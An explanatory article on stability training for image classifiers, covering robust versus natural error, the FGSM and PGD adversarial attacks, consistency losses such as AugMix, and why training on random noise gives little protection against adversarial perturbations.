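# Stability Training and Its Limits Against Adversarial Inputs

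## What does it mean for a network to be stable, accurate and robust?

Stability training is a method for making a neural network's output less sensitive to small changes in its input. It adds a penalty, the stability loss, whenever the network gives different outputs for an input and a slightly altered copy of it. Zheng, Song and colleagues proposed it for image recognition in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (2016), after finding that leading networks could give very different outputs for pictures that look the same to a person. In two neighbouring video frames, the score for "fox" was 27% and then 63%, so a system with a 50% threshold would find the fox only in the second.

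Nobody had tampered with those frames. An attacker can search for the small change that does the most damage, which is much harder to withstand. To judge whether stability training helps against an attacker, we need to distinguish three properties that everyday language confuses. A network is stable near an input if its output changes little when the input changes little. It is accurate on that input if its answer is right. It is robust there if its answer is right and stays right under every change the attacker is allowed to make. Applying these definitions requires one measure of change for inputs and another for outputs.

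### Scores, probabilities and the decision boundary

An image classifier takes in a list of numbers, one for each pixel of a grey image and three for each pixel of a colour image, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, is a list of 3,072 numbers. The network computes one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the scores z into probabilities p:

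pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential in softmax makes every entry positive, and the division makes the entries sum to one. If the scores for fox, dog and cat are 1.95, 0.69 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and the classifier returns the most probable label, "fox". The margin is the gap between the two highest scores, here 1.26.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest scores are equal. As an input approaches the boundary, the margin between these scores shrinks to zero, but the predicted label changes only when the input crosses it. The probabilities can therefore change considerably without changing the label, though a slight change is enough when the margin is small. A stability loss acts on the probabilities or other outputs, while accuracy measures only how often the predicted label is correct.

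### Measuring change

For inputs, most of the literature uses norms. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the common ones. The L2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between two images. The L-infinity distance is the largest difference in any single value:

‖x − x′‖₂ = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )  and  ‖x − x′‖∞ = maxᵢ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|

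Under an L-infinity limit, every pixel value has the same allowance and the attacker may use it on all of them at once.

One change to an image can be larger than another in L-infinity distance but smaller in L2 distance. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or about 0.031, gives an L-infinity distance of 0.031 and an L2 distance of 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 1 in both norms. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no such metric perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person. The choice of norm is a modelling decision, and a result for one norm may not hold for another.

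For outputs, the usual measures compare two probability distributions p and q. Cross-entropy is

H(p, q) = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

In ordinary training, p is the true label, with a 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere, so the sum reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the right class. If the picture shows a fox, a probability of 0.70 for "fox" gives a loss of 0.36 (with natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.50 gives a loss of 0.69.

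The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, subtracts from the cross-entropy the part that p would incur even against itself, its entropy H(p):

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ) = H(p, q) − H(p)

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. It is not strictly a distance, since swapping p and q generally changes the value. Suppose altering the fox picture changes the network's output from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The cross-entropy between the two outputs is 0.899, the entropy of the first is 0.802, and the divergence is 0.097. The calculation doesn't use the true label, so the divergence would still be 0.097 if the picture showed a dog, even though the change would then have moved the output towards the right answer.

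### The smoothness assumption and its failure

Machine learning has long relied on the idea that similar inputs should have similar outputs. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) described this idea, called smoothness, as the most basic of the general assumptions built into learning algorithms. If x is close to y, then f(x) is generally close to f(y), where f is the function to learn. They worried that smoothness was not enough, because a function that depends on many interacting factors may have exponentially many ups and downs, and a learner that only interpolates between neighbouring examples would need training data for each of them. They wanted to add further assumptions. The smoothness of trained networks very near their training examples was not in dispute.

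A year later Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that it does not hold for deep networks. They took a correctly classified image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r, in L2 distance, that would make the network label x + r as l while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Because solving this exactly is hard, they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label, adjusting the weight until they found a small change that produced the wrong label.

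"Intriguing properties of neural networks" found small distortions that caused misclassification for every network and sample tested, and named the distorted inputs adversarial examples. AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled an assortment of ordinary photographs "ostrich" after an average distortion of about 0.0065 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit pixel. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, distortions of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them were still classified correctly.

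Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of the MNIST training set. They made adversarial examples for one network, enlarged the distortions to 0.1, and fed the results to the other, which misclassified 43% of them. With random noise of the same size, it misclassified 2.7%. The weakness is evidently related to the data and how networks learn from it, rather than to a quirk of one training run, and an attacker can exploit it without seeing the exact network under attack.

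### Budgets and attacks

In most later work, an adversarial example is an input that the network misclassifies even though it lies within a fixed distance ε of a clean input that the network classifies correctly. The distance ε is called the perturbation budget, and it must be stated together with the norm used to measure it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, because an 8-bit image already discards detail that fine. Budgets in current use are larger. The usual L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which is justified by the judgement that people still see the same object.

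Goodfellow and colleagues also explained how such small changes can matter. If a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by ε·m·n. The effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. For a CIFAR-10 image and a budget of 8/255, the sum moves by about 96m. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 would typically move it by about m.

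Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. The result is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ L(x, y) )

Here L is the training loss for the true label y, and the gradient ∇ₓL gives the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value increases. One backward pass computes all of these rates. The attack uses only their signs, moving every pixel value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this single step produced a 99.9% error rate in a simple softmax classifier. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

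The gradient at x describes the loss only in the neighbourhood of x, and a full-size step can overshoot into a region where the slope is different. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. Their version starts from a random point within the budget and then repeats

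x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(x⁽ᵗ⁾, y) ) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection, which returns any point that has strayed outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity budget, projection just clips each value back to within ε of its original. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, all in units of 1/255. Seven such steps could carry a value 14 units from its starting point, so the projection has real work to do.

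Measured robust accuracy depends on the strength of the attack. A CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on attacked images classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. A stronger attack might succeed where a weaker one fails, so testing with an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Prach and Lampert (2024) note in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* that computing the exact figure is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for every network.

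### Two ways to fail under attack

For a classifier f and n test images xᵢ with true labels yᵢ, Prach and Lampert write natural accuracy and robust accuracy as two shares that differ in one condition:

- natural accuracy: the share of images with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ
- robust accuracy: the share of images with f(x′) = yᵢ for every x′ within ε of xᵢ

Robustness at an image requires the network to classify every image within ε of it correctly. This includes the clean image, since the attacker may change nothing. A network is therefore robust at an image exactly when its label for the clean image is correct and no change within ε alters that label.

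*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) defines accuracy and robustness mathematically for a classifier with two classes, Y = +1 and Y = −1. The classifier computes a score f(X) whose sign is the predicted class, and the decision boundary is where f equals zero. A prediction is correct when f(X)·Y is positive, so natural error is the probability that f(X)·Y ≤ 0. Robust error is the probability that some X′ within ε of X has f(X′)·Y ≤ 0.

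Take an input that counts towards robust error, and ask whether the network was right about the clean version. If it was wrong, X itself serves as the failing point, and the input already counts towards natural error. If it was right, then f(X) has the same sign as Y, while some X′ within reach has a score of zero or of the opposite sign. In that case f(X)·f(X′) ≤ 0, which is how Zhang and colleagues define lying within ε of the decision boundary. They call the probability of this second case the boundary error. No input can belong to both cases, so the probabilities add:

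robust error = natural error + boundary error

The same reasoning holds with more than two classes, with "another label within reach" in place of a change of sign.

Suppose a network classifies 100 test images. It gets 10 wrong with no attacker present. It gets another 30 right, but an attacker with the stated budget can make it misclassify them. Natural error is 10%, boundary error is 30%, robust error is 40%, and robust accuracy is the remaining 60%.

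Greater stability can fix only the 30 images that make up the boundary error. If the network's labels stopped changing within the budget and its clean answers stayed the same, boundary error would fall to zero and robust accuracy would rise to 90%. The other 10 images would stay wrong, and some of them might now be wrong at every point within the budget. Reducing natural error requires information about which answers are right, which comparing two outputs doesn't provide. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave their training method, TRADES, a separate loss term for each kind of error.

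In practice, the boundary term is often much larger than the other term. The table applies the decomposition to two networks from Mądry and colleagues and to the most robust CIFAR-10 model among the 186 defended models that Bunzel (2026) compared in *VanillaBench*. The last row uses AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. Any attack can miss adversarial inputs, so the boundary errors are minimum values.

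| Network | L-infinity budget and attack | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Natural error | Boundary error, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.3, FGSM | 99.2% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on attacked images (2017) | 8/255, PGD with 20 steps | 87.3% | 45.8% | 12.7% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10, most robust model listed | 8/255, AutoAttack | 93.6% | 75.28% | 6.4% | 18.3% |

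The ordinary MNIST network is almost perfectly accurate, but a small perturbation can push nearly all the images it classifies correctly across a decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, natural error has fallen by about half since 2017 and boundary error by rather more than half, yet boundary error still makes up roughly three quarters of the best model's robust error. That model's natural error could also fall further, since Bunzel reports 99.5% clean accuracy for the best ordinary model. Prach and Lampert take human vision as evidence that both errors can be small at once, because people usually name the object in a picture correctly and perturbations of this size do not mislead them.

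## How does stability training work, and what does it protect against?

Zheng and colleagues kept the loss that the network already used for its task and added the stability loss to it. For a clean image x and a perturbed copy x′, with f(x) for the network's output, the objective is

L(x, x′) = L₀(x) + α · D( f(x), f(x′) )

L₀ is the task loss, D is a distance between two outputs, and α sets the weight of the stability loss. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary training. When α is very large, the loss is lowest for a network that gives every image the same output, which is perfectly stable but useless. The designer therefore has to tune α, and Zheng and colleagues searched between 0.001 and 1.

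### Noise as a stand-in for other distortions

The distortions that concerned Zheng and colleagues were everyday ones, namely JPEG compression, shrinking to a thumbnail and cropping. They could have made their training copies in exactly those ways. They decided against it because too many kinds of distortion upset a network, and training against one kind does not protect it from the others. Instead they added independent Gaussian noise to every pixel value:

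x′ₖ = xₖ + εₖ, with εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Here k indexes the pixels, and σ, the strength of the noise, is the same for all of them. At σ = 0.04, one of the paper's settings, about two thirds of the pixel values change by less than ten steps on the 0–255 brightness scale. Every training step uses a new noisy copy, so over time the network trains on many slightly different versions of each image.

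They hoped that unstructured noise would simulate many distortions at once, though it was not obvious that it would. When they subtracted distorted images from the originals, the differences for thumbnails and crops followed the edges of objects. Only JPEG compression left something closer to unstructured noise.

In each training step, the same network processes the clean image and its copy. The clean output determines the task loss, both outputs determine the stability loss, and the training algorithm updates the weights to reduce a weighted sum of the two losses. Processing two images per example doubles the forward-pass computation. Zheng and colleagues avoided most of this extra computation by training on the task loss alone at first, then adding the stability loss for fine-tuning, when they adjusted only the final fully connected layers. They report that this worked as well as training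 the whole network with the stability loss from the start.

### Distances for embeddings and for classifiers

The choice of D depends on what the network produces. One of their networks ranked images by similarity. It turned each image into an embedding, a list of 64 numbers, placed so that images that look alike lie close together. Its training examples were triplets consisting of a query image, a similar image and a less similar one, and its task loss was

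L₀ = max( 0, g + d(query, similar) − d(query, dissimilar) )

where d is the distance between two embeddings. The loss reaches zero once the similar image is closer to the query than the dissimilar image is, by at least the gap g. For this network the stability loss is the L2 distance between the embedding of an image and that of its noisy copy, with a noisy copy made for each image in the triplet.

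For classifiers, Zheng and colleagues name the KL divergence as their distance, but the formula they print is the cross-entropy:

D = −Σⱼ pⱼ(x) log pⱼ(x′)

The two differ by the entropy of the clean prediction. Suppose a classifier gives fox, dog and cat the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the clean image, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the copy. The cross-entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.5 + 0.2 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.2) = 0.485 + 0.241 + 0.161 = 0.887

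The entropy of the clean prediction is 0.802, which leaves a KL divergence of 0.085. More than nine tenths of the printed loss therefore measures the uncertainty of the network's prediction on the clean image, not the change between the two outputs. The table compares this pair of predictions with two others.

| Clean prediction | Prediction on the copy | Cross-entropy | Entropy of clean prediction | KL divergence |
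|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.887 | 0.802 | 0.085 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.802 | 0.802 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.80, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.326 | 0.232 | 0.094 |

The outputs in the second row are identical, but the cross-entropy is 0.802, and the network can lower it only by becoming more confident. The outputs in the third row differ slightly more than those in the first, as measured by KL divergence, but their cross-entropy is less than half as large because both predictions are confident. Minimising the printed formula therefore encourages confidence as well as stability.

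Bachman, Alsharif and Precup (2014), in *Learning with Pseudo-Ensembles*, had already split a penalty of their own into divergence and entropy in this way. They noted that penalising entropy works well when many training examples have no label. The effect of the entropy term also depends on the program. If the program treats the clean prediction as a fixed target, the entropy is constant and both formulas change the weights in the same way. If the gradient flows through both predictions, the entropy term does make the network more confident, even in the wrong class when it misclassifies an image.

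Neither version of the stability loss uses the true label. The loss falls whether the clean image's prediction moves towards the copy's or the reverse, so only the task loss on the clean image trains the network to give correct answers.

### The contrast with data augmentation

Data augmentation also trains on altered copies, but it computes the task loss on each copy using the original's label. In the example, the loss on the copy is −ln 0.5 = 0.69 if the true label is "fox" and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it is "dog". Augmentation moves the copy's prediction towards the label, whereas stability training moves it towards the prediction for the clean image.

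Zheng and colleagues kept noisy images out of the task loss in stability training because augmenting the training data with Gaussian noise damaged performance on the original task. They scored their ranking network on hand-labelled triplets, subtracting the number it ordered incorrectly from the number it ordered correctly among the 30 images closest to each query. The network scored 7,312 without noise, but training it on noisy copies with the ranking loss lowered the score to 6,300 at σ = 0.1 and 5,065 at σ = 0.2, a 31% drop. They describe this as underfitting, meaning that the network no longer learned the original task well.

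The two methods are closer relatives than this result suggests. For a linear classifier they can be identical, as a derivation by Bachman and colleagues makes clear. Take a classifier that computes each class score fⱼ as a weighted sum of the inputs and applies softmax. Write A(f) for log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). The loss for a true label y is then A(f) − f_y. Zero-mean noise on the inputs raises a weighted sum as much as it lowers it, so on average over the noise every score stays where it was. The average label loss on noisy copies, with E for that average, is therefore

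E[L₀(x′)] = E[A(f(x′))] − f_y(x) = L₀(x) + E[A(f(x′))] − A(f(x))

The KL divergence between the clean and noisy predictions expands to

KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) = Σⱼ pⱼ(x) · ( fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x′) ) + A(f(x′)) − A(f(x))

The sum in the middle averages to zero, leaving exactly the extra term in the line above. Training a linear classifier on labelled noisy copies is therefore the same as training it on clean images with a KL stability loss at α = 1. The extra term does not depend on the label because the noise leaves the average score of the true class unchanged.

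In a deep network, noise can shift the average scores, and then the label does affect how the network treats the copies. Stability training also lets the designer choose an α well below 1. Bachman and colleagues tested a closely related case on MNIST using dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Ordinary dropout training, which applies the label loss to the thinned-out networks, gave an error of 1.05%. Applying the label loss only to the full network, with a KL penalty for disagreement, gave 1.08%. Keeping the labels away from the perturbed outputs made almost no difference there, whereas in the ranking experiment it helped under noise strong enough to interfere with the task.

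### Compressed, resized and cropped images

The main classification test used Inception, a leading image classifier at the time, and ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. Zheng and colleagues evaluated Inception on the validation images and on JPEG versions of them at quality 50 and quality 10 out of 100. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the most probable label is right, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right label is among the five most probable.

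| Validation images | Top-1, ordinary training | Top-1, stability training | Top-5, ordinary training | Top-5, stability training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.8% | 77.9% | 93.9% | 93.6% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 75.1% | 75.7% | 92.4% | 92.7% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61.1% | 67.9% | 83.0% | 88.3% |

Stability training had no measurable effect on accuracy on the original images, where the differences were within the statistical error of 0.3 points. At quality 50 it helped only slightly. Under heavy compression the ordinary network lost 16.7 points of top-1 accuracy and the stabilised one lost 10.0, so stability training reduced the drop by about 40%. The stabilised network had never trained on compressed copies, so this result is the paper's best evidence that training with Gaussian noise can protect against a different distortion.

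The second task was to detect near-duplicates, pairs of images that differ only through processing. A search engine needs this to avoid showing the same picture twice. Zheng and colleagues collected 650,000 images from Google Image Search and paired each with a distorted copy. They also took 900,000 pairs of different images, each pair from the results of a single search, as examples that should not match. The program classifies two images as near-duplicates if the distance between their embeddings is below a threshold. With ordinary training, 76% of the JPEG pairs at quality 50 had a distance below 0.1, and stability training raised this to 86%.

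Stability training improved duplicate detection, though the ordinary network was already good at it. Precision is the share of declared duplicates that are real, and recall is the share of real duplicates that the program finds. Stability training raised recall on JPEG pairs by 3.0 percentage points with the threshold set for 98% precision, and on thumbnails by 1.0 point with the threshold set for 99.5% precision.

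In the ranking task the gains were smaller still. Stability training raised the score from 7,312 to 7,368 on the original images, from 7,286 to 7,360 on compressed ones, from 7,298 to 7,322 on crops and from 7,160 to 7,172 on thumbnails. Zheng and colleagues write that the stabilised network scored higher on distorted images than the ordinary network did on the originals. This is true for compression and cropping but not for thumbnails, where the stabilised network scored well below 7,312. Shrinking the images lowered the ordinary network's score the most, and stability training recovered very little of that loss.

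### Which distortions carry over to which

The ImageNet experiment compares stability training only with ordinary training. In *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) compared it with data augmentation on several distortions, varying both the distortion used for training and the one used for testing. They trained ResNet18, a medium-sized image classifier, on 200 ImageNet classes with 450 training images each. After 30 epochs (passes through the training set) on clean images, they continued for ten more with either augmentation or a stability loss.

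They sorted the distortions into noise (Gaussian noise, JPEG compression, thumbnail resizing and images made by FGSM, the one-step attack) and geometric changes (rotation and cropping). For each distortion, they also specified a strength that might plausibly occur in an application, such as σ = 0.05 for Gaussian noise, quality 30 for JPEG or a rotation of up to 30 degrees.

With Gaussian noise in both training and testing, augmentation beat stability training at σ = 0.05, provided that it altered every training image and had good settings. At other noise levels it did worse than stability training. With the worst settings, augmented models lost much of their accuracy even on clean images. Altering only half the images limited this loss but also lowered the best accuracy that augmentation reached. The results of stability training varied much less across settings, which is useful when the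 distortion is not known in advance and the settings cannot be tuned for it.

Stability training and data augmentation are hard to compare fairly. With equal batch sizes and epochs, stability training processes twice as many images, but giving augmentation the same number of images means using each label twice as often. Laermann and colleagues therefore also trained models with augmentation for 20 epochs. The best of these models hardly improved and the worst improved considerably, but the gap between them was still wider than with stability training.

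The gap between stability training and augmentation was clearest when training and testing used different distortions. After training on thumbnails, even the best augmented model was nearly 10% worse on JPEG images than the network trained without distortion. Stability training on thumbnails did no harm but helped little. For tests within the noise group, stability training worked best when the training distortion was Gaussian noise, whatever the test distortion. Augmentation always worked best when the training and test distortions matched. The stability training results support Zheng and colleagues' decision to train on Gaussian noise, but only for noise distortions.

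Rotation required a change to the loss. The KL divergence is asymmetric, and in the form KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)) it treats the clean image as the reference. That makes sense when one image is clean and the other noisy. A photograph taken at a slight angle is no less natural than an upright one, so Laermann and colleagues averaged the two directions:

D = ½ · [ KL( p(x) ‖ p(x′) ) + KL( p(x′) ‖ p(x) ) ]

For the fox example, the two directions give 0.085 and 0.092, so their average barely differs from the original loss. The gap is larger when the copy gives substantial probability to a class that had almost none in the clean prediction. If the clean prediction is 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and the copy's is 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, the first direction gives 0.62 and the second 1.57. The symmetrical loss therefore penalizes such a change more heavily than the original loss does.

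The symmetrical loss improved accuracy on rotated images at every angle tested. The original loss was still better on upright images, where the worst model trained with the symmetrical loss was less accurate than the network without stability training. The symmetrical loss also worked best when the network was trained on shifted crops and tested on rotated images, so some protection carried over from one geometric distortion to another.

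Training on one group gave no useful protection against the other. A network trained on noise handled geometric changes no better than an untreated one. This fits how the copies work, since adding independent noise to each pixel leaves an object where it is, while a rotation moves it to different pixels. Training on both noisy and rotated copies with the symmetrical loss gave the best accuracy on rotated images throughout the range.

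The evidence comes from one network design and a coarse search, with only three values of α. The "best" models were chosen by their scores on the test images at the practical strength, so their figures indicate what each method can reach rather than what a designer could expect. The finding that stability training is less sensitive to its settings does not depend on how the best models were chosen.

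### Older and younger relatives

Penalising disagreement predates the name "stability training". Bachman and colleagues described a "parent" network and the "child" networks produced by randomly perturbing it, for instance through dropout. They called the collection a pseudo-ensemble and penalised differences between its members, in some experiments at the hidden layers too. Input noise is a special case, because one can add a first layer that copies the input and perturb that layer.

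Most of the early work aimed at learning from few labels. The penalty needs no labels, so it can also be applied to unlabelled images. In *Regularization With Stochastic Transformations and Perturbations for Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Sajjadi, Javanmardi and Tasdizen (2016) passed each image through a network four or five times with different random transformations or dropout patterns. They penalised the squared difference between every pair of predictions. On MNIST with only 100 labelled digits, this reduced the error from 5.44% to 0.76%. With all 60,000 labels, the error fell from 0.32% to 0.29%.

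Natural error can fall in this setting because the penalty extends the labels to unlabelled images that the network treats similarly. When every training image already has a label, the penalty has little to add, which is consistent with the unchanged accuracy on clean ImageNet images. Sajjadi and colleagues warned that the penalty alone allows trivial solutions, because a network can satisfy it without favouring any class. They added a second label-free loss that favours predictions close to 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, and the error on MNIST with 100 labels fell further, to 0.55%.

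*Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018) classifies these methods as consistency regularization. It treats the pseudo-ensemble penalty and the loss of Sajjadi and colleagues as the same basic technique, also known as the Π-Model.

A variant by Usama and Chang (2018), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks with Lipschitz Continuity*, responds to the worry that flattening a network everywhere limits what it can represent. They also make copies with Gaussian noise, but divide the change in output by the change in input and penalise only the excess over a chosen limit M:

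penalty = β · max( 0, ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖ − M )

The training penalizes changes in the output only when they exceed a limit. On MNIST digits with very strong noise (σ = 1), it raised accuracy from 65% to 78%, and on clean digits from 97% to 98%. Training and testing used the same type of noise, so the experiment gives no evidence that the gains transfer to other distortions.

AugMix (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019), a method of preparing training images, is the most widely used descendant of stability training for image corruption. It replaces the copies made by adding Gaussian noise with more varied ones. To make one copy, the program builds three chains of one to three random edits, such as rotating the image or reducing its number of brightness levels. It applies each chain to the original and averages the three results with random weights. It then blends this average with the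 original, again at random, so that the copy stays fairly realistic.

Two such copies go through the network with the clean image. The label loss applies to the clean prediction only, as in stability training. The penalty is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of the three predictions with their average M = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃)/3:

JS = ⅓ · [ KL(p₁ ‖ M) + KL(p₂ ‖ M) + KL(p₃ ‖ M) ]

The Jensen-Shannon divergence treats all three predictions alike. Its maximum for three predictions is ln 3, or about 1.10, whereas a KL divergence can grow without limit when the prediction for a copy assigns almost no probability to a class that is likely under the clean prediction.

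Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix on corruption benchmarks, which apply 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital distortion to standard test images at five strengths. They removed from AugMix any edit that overlapped with these corruptions. The corruptions are fixed in advance, whereas an attacker using PGD searches for the weak points of a particular network. On ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, the usual score expresses a network's errors as a percentage of AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions. AugMix reduced this score from 80.6 to 68.4, and error on clean images fell from 23.9% to 22.4%.

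They also measured stability directly and on a large scale, using short videos in which an image gradually becomes brighter, tilts or changes in some other way. They counted how often the predicted label flips between neighbouring frames, as it did with the two fox frames, and again expressed the result relative to AlexNet. AugMix lowered this relative flip rate from 57.2% to 37.4%.

To measure how much of this comes from the penalty, Hendrycks and colleagues tested the method's components separately on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

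| Training method | Error on corrupted CIFAR-10 | Error on corrupted CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Random edits | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random edits with consistency loss | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed chains of edits | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Mixed chains with consistency loss (AugMix) | 11.2% | 35.9% |

Adding the loss improved results by 1.9 to 3.9 points in all four comparisons. But most of the improvement came from the varied copies, which alone lowered the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 by 13.8 points. Adding the loss lowered it by another 1.9. Augmentation with well-chosen copies is evidently much better than the noisy augmentation that Zheng and colleagues rejected.

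### Consistency losses on recent benchmarks

In 2025, such losses were still part of the leading methods on small images. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi et al., 2025) reports that NoisyMix ranked highest for corrupted CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. NoisyMix combines AugMix and its Jensen–Shannon loss with noise and mixing inside the network.

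Siedel and colleagues then surpassed NoisyMix without a consistency loss. They trained on a mix of real and computer-generated images, repainted some in the style of random artworks, and added simple random edits. Their method reached 93.5% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10, compared with 92.8% for NoisyMix at both training lengths, and 74.9% on corrupted CIFAR-100, compared with at most 72.8% for NoisyMix. On a corrupted set of small ImageNet images, the difference was about nine points.

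When they added the Jensen–Shannon loss to their own method, accuracy on corrupted images changed by +0.23 points on CIFAR-10, −0.76 on CIFAR-100 and −2.94 on the small ImageNet pictures. Each figure is the best of three runs, so the first change means little. The last is large enough to count against the loss, which also triples the number of images that pass through the network. Their method is also slow to train because it repaints images. On CIFAR-100, training takes 2.7 times as long as the baseline, compared with 2.1 times for NoisyMix.

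AugMix is now a middling baseline on full-sized ImageNet pictures. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an ImageNet-C score, where lower is better, of 76.7 for an ordinary ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18, and 72.8 with AugMix. That improvement of 3.9 points is much smaller than the 12.2 in the original AugMix experiments. TrivialAugment, which applies random edits without a consistency loss, does better at 70.3. A modern training recipe with stronger augmentation and better optimisation reaches 66.5, and the same kind of recipe on ConvNeXt-base, a newer network, reaches 53.6. Changing both the network and the training recipe therefore improved the score far more than adding AugMix to the ordinary ResNet-50 did.

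Yang and colleagues propose a method that compares clean and altered images at the first stage of the network instead of at the output. Early in training, it keeps the filters whose responses change least when the image is corrupted and replaces the others with flipped or rearranged versions of those it kept. Adding the method to AugMix improved the ImageNet-C score from 72.8 to 68.1 (lower is better), but accuracy on clean images fell from 76.2% to 74.9%.

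In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026), Yang's group also examined where in a network AugMix takes effect. They trained a simple classifier on the features at successive depths of a ResNet-50 and measured how much accuracy each classifier lost on corrupted images. AugMix reduced this drop considerably in the deep layers but barely changed it in the shallow ones. Training can evidently lower a loss on the output without much changing how the early layers process an image. This helps explain why Zheng and colleagues lost nothing by fine-tuning only the final layers.

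## Why can a network that resists random noise still fail against an adversary?

Training on noisy copies protects well against compression and noise, but hardly at all against an attacker. Zhang and colleagues implemented the method of Zheng and colleagues on CIFAR-10, and the network classified 94.64% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.15% under 20-step PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). Natural error was therefore 5.36%, and boundary error was at least 94.49%.

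The same network design reached 95.29% natural accuracy with ordinary training, so the stability loss lowered accuracy on clean images only slightly. With standard adversarial training, which makes its copies by running an attack, the design kept 47.04% accuracy under the same PGD test. Zhang and colleagues used the same batch size and learning rate for all the methods they trained, but they do not state how strong the noise was, so it is unclear whether stronger noise would have helped. The geometry of inputs with thousands of values suggests it would not have helped much.

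### A linear score in 3,072 dimensions

A simple two-class classifier computes a single score, f(x) = w·x + b, and chooses the class by the sign of the score. In this example, its input is a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values. If w has L2 length 1 and its weights are all the same size, some positive and some negative, then each weight has an absolute value of 1/√3072, or about 0.018.

Now add independent Gaussian noise with σ = 8/255 to every value. Some of the 3,072 small changes raise the score and others lower it, so they largely cancel. The score moves by a random amount with standard deviation

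σ · ‖w‖₂ = 8/255 ≈ 0.03

An adversary with a budget of 8/255 avoids the cancellation by using the signs of the weights, as FGSM does, and lowers the score by

ε · Σₖ |wₖ| = (8/255) · √3072 ≈ 1.74

The adversary moves the score about 55 times as far as typical noise does. This factor is the square root of 3,072, and it is larger for larger images.

If the clean image has a score of 0.5, noise changes the label only when it lowers the score by at least 16 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁷. To change the label, the adversary needs to alter each value by only 2.3/255, less than a third of the budget.

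The adversary's advantage comes from the direction of its change, not the size. In L2 distance, the adversarial copy and a typical noisy copy both lie 1.74 from the clean image. All of the adversary's change lies along w. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is almost perpendicular to w, and on average only 1/3072 of the squared length of the noise lies along it.

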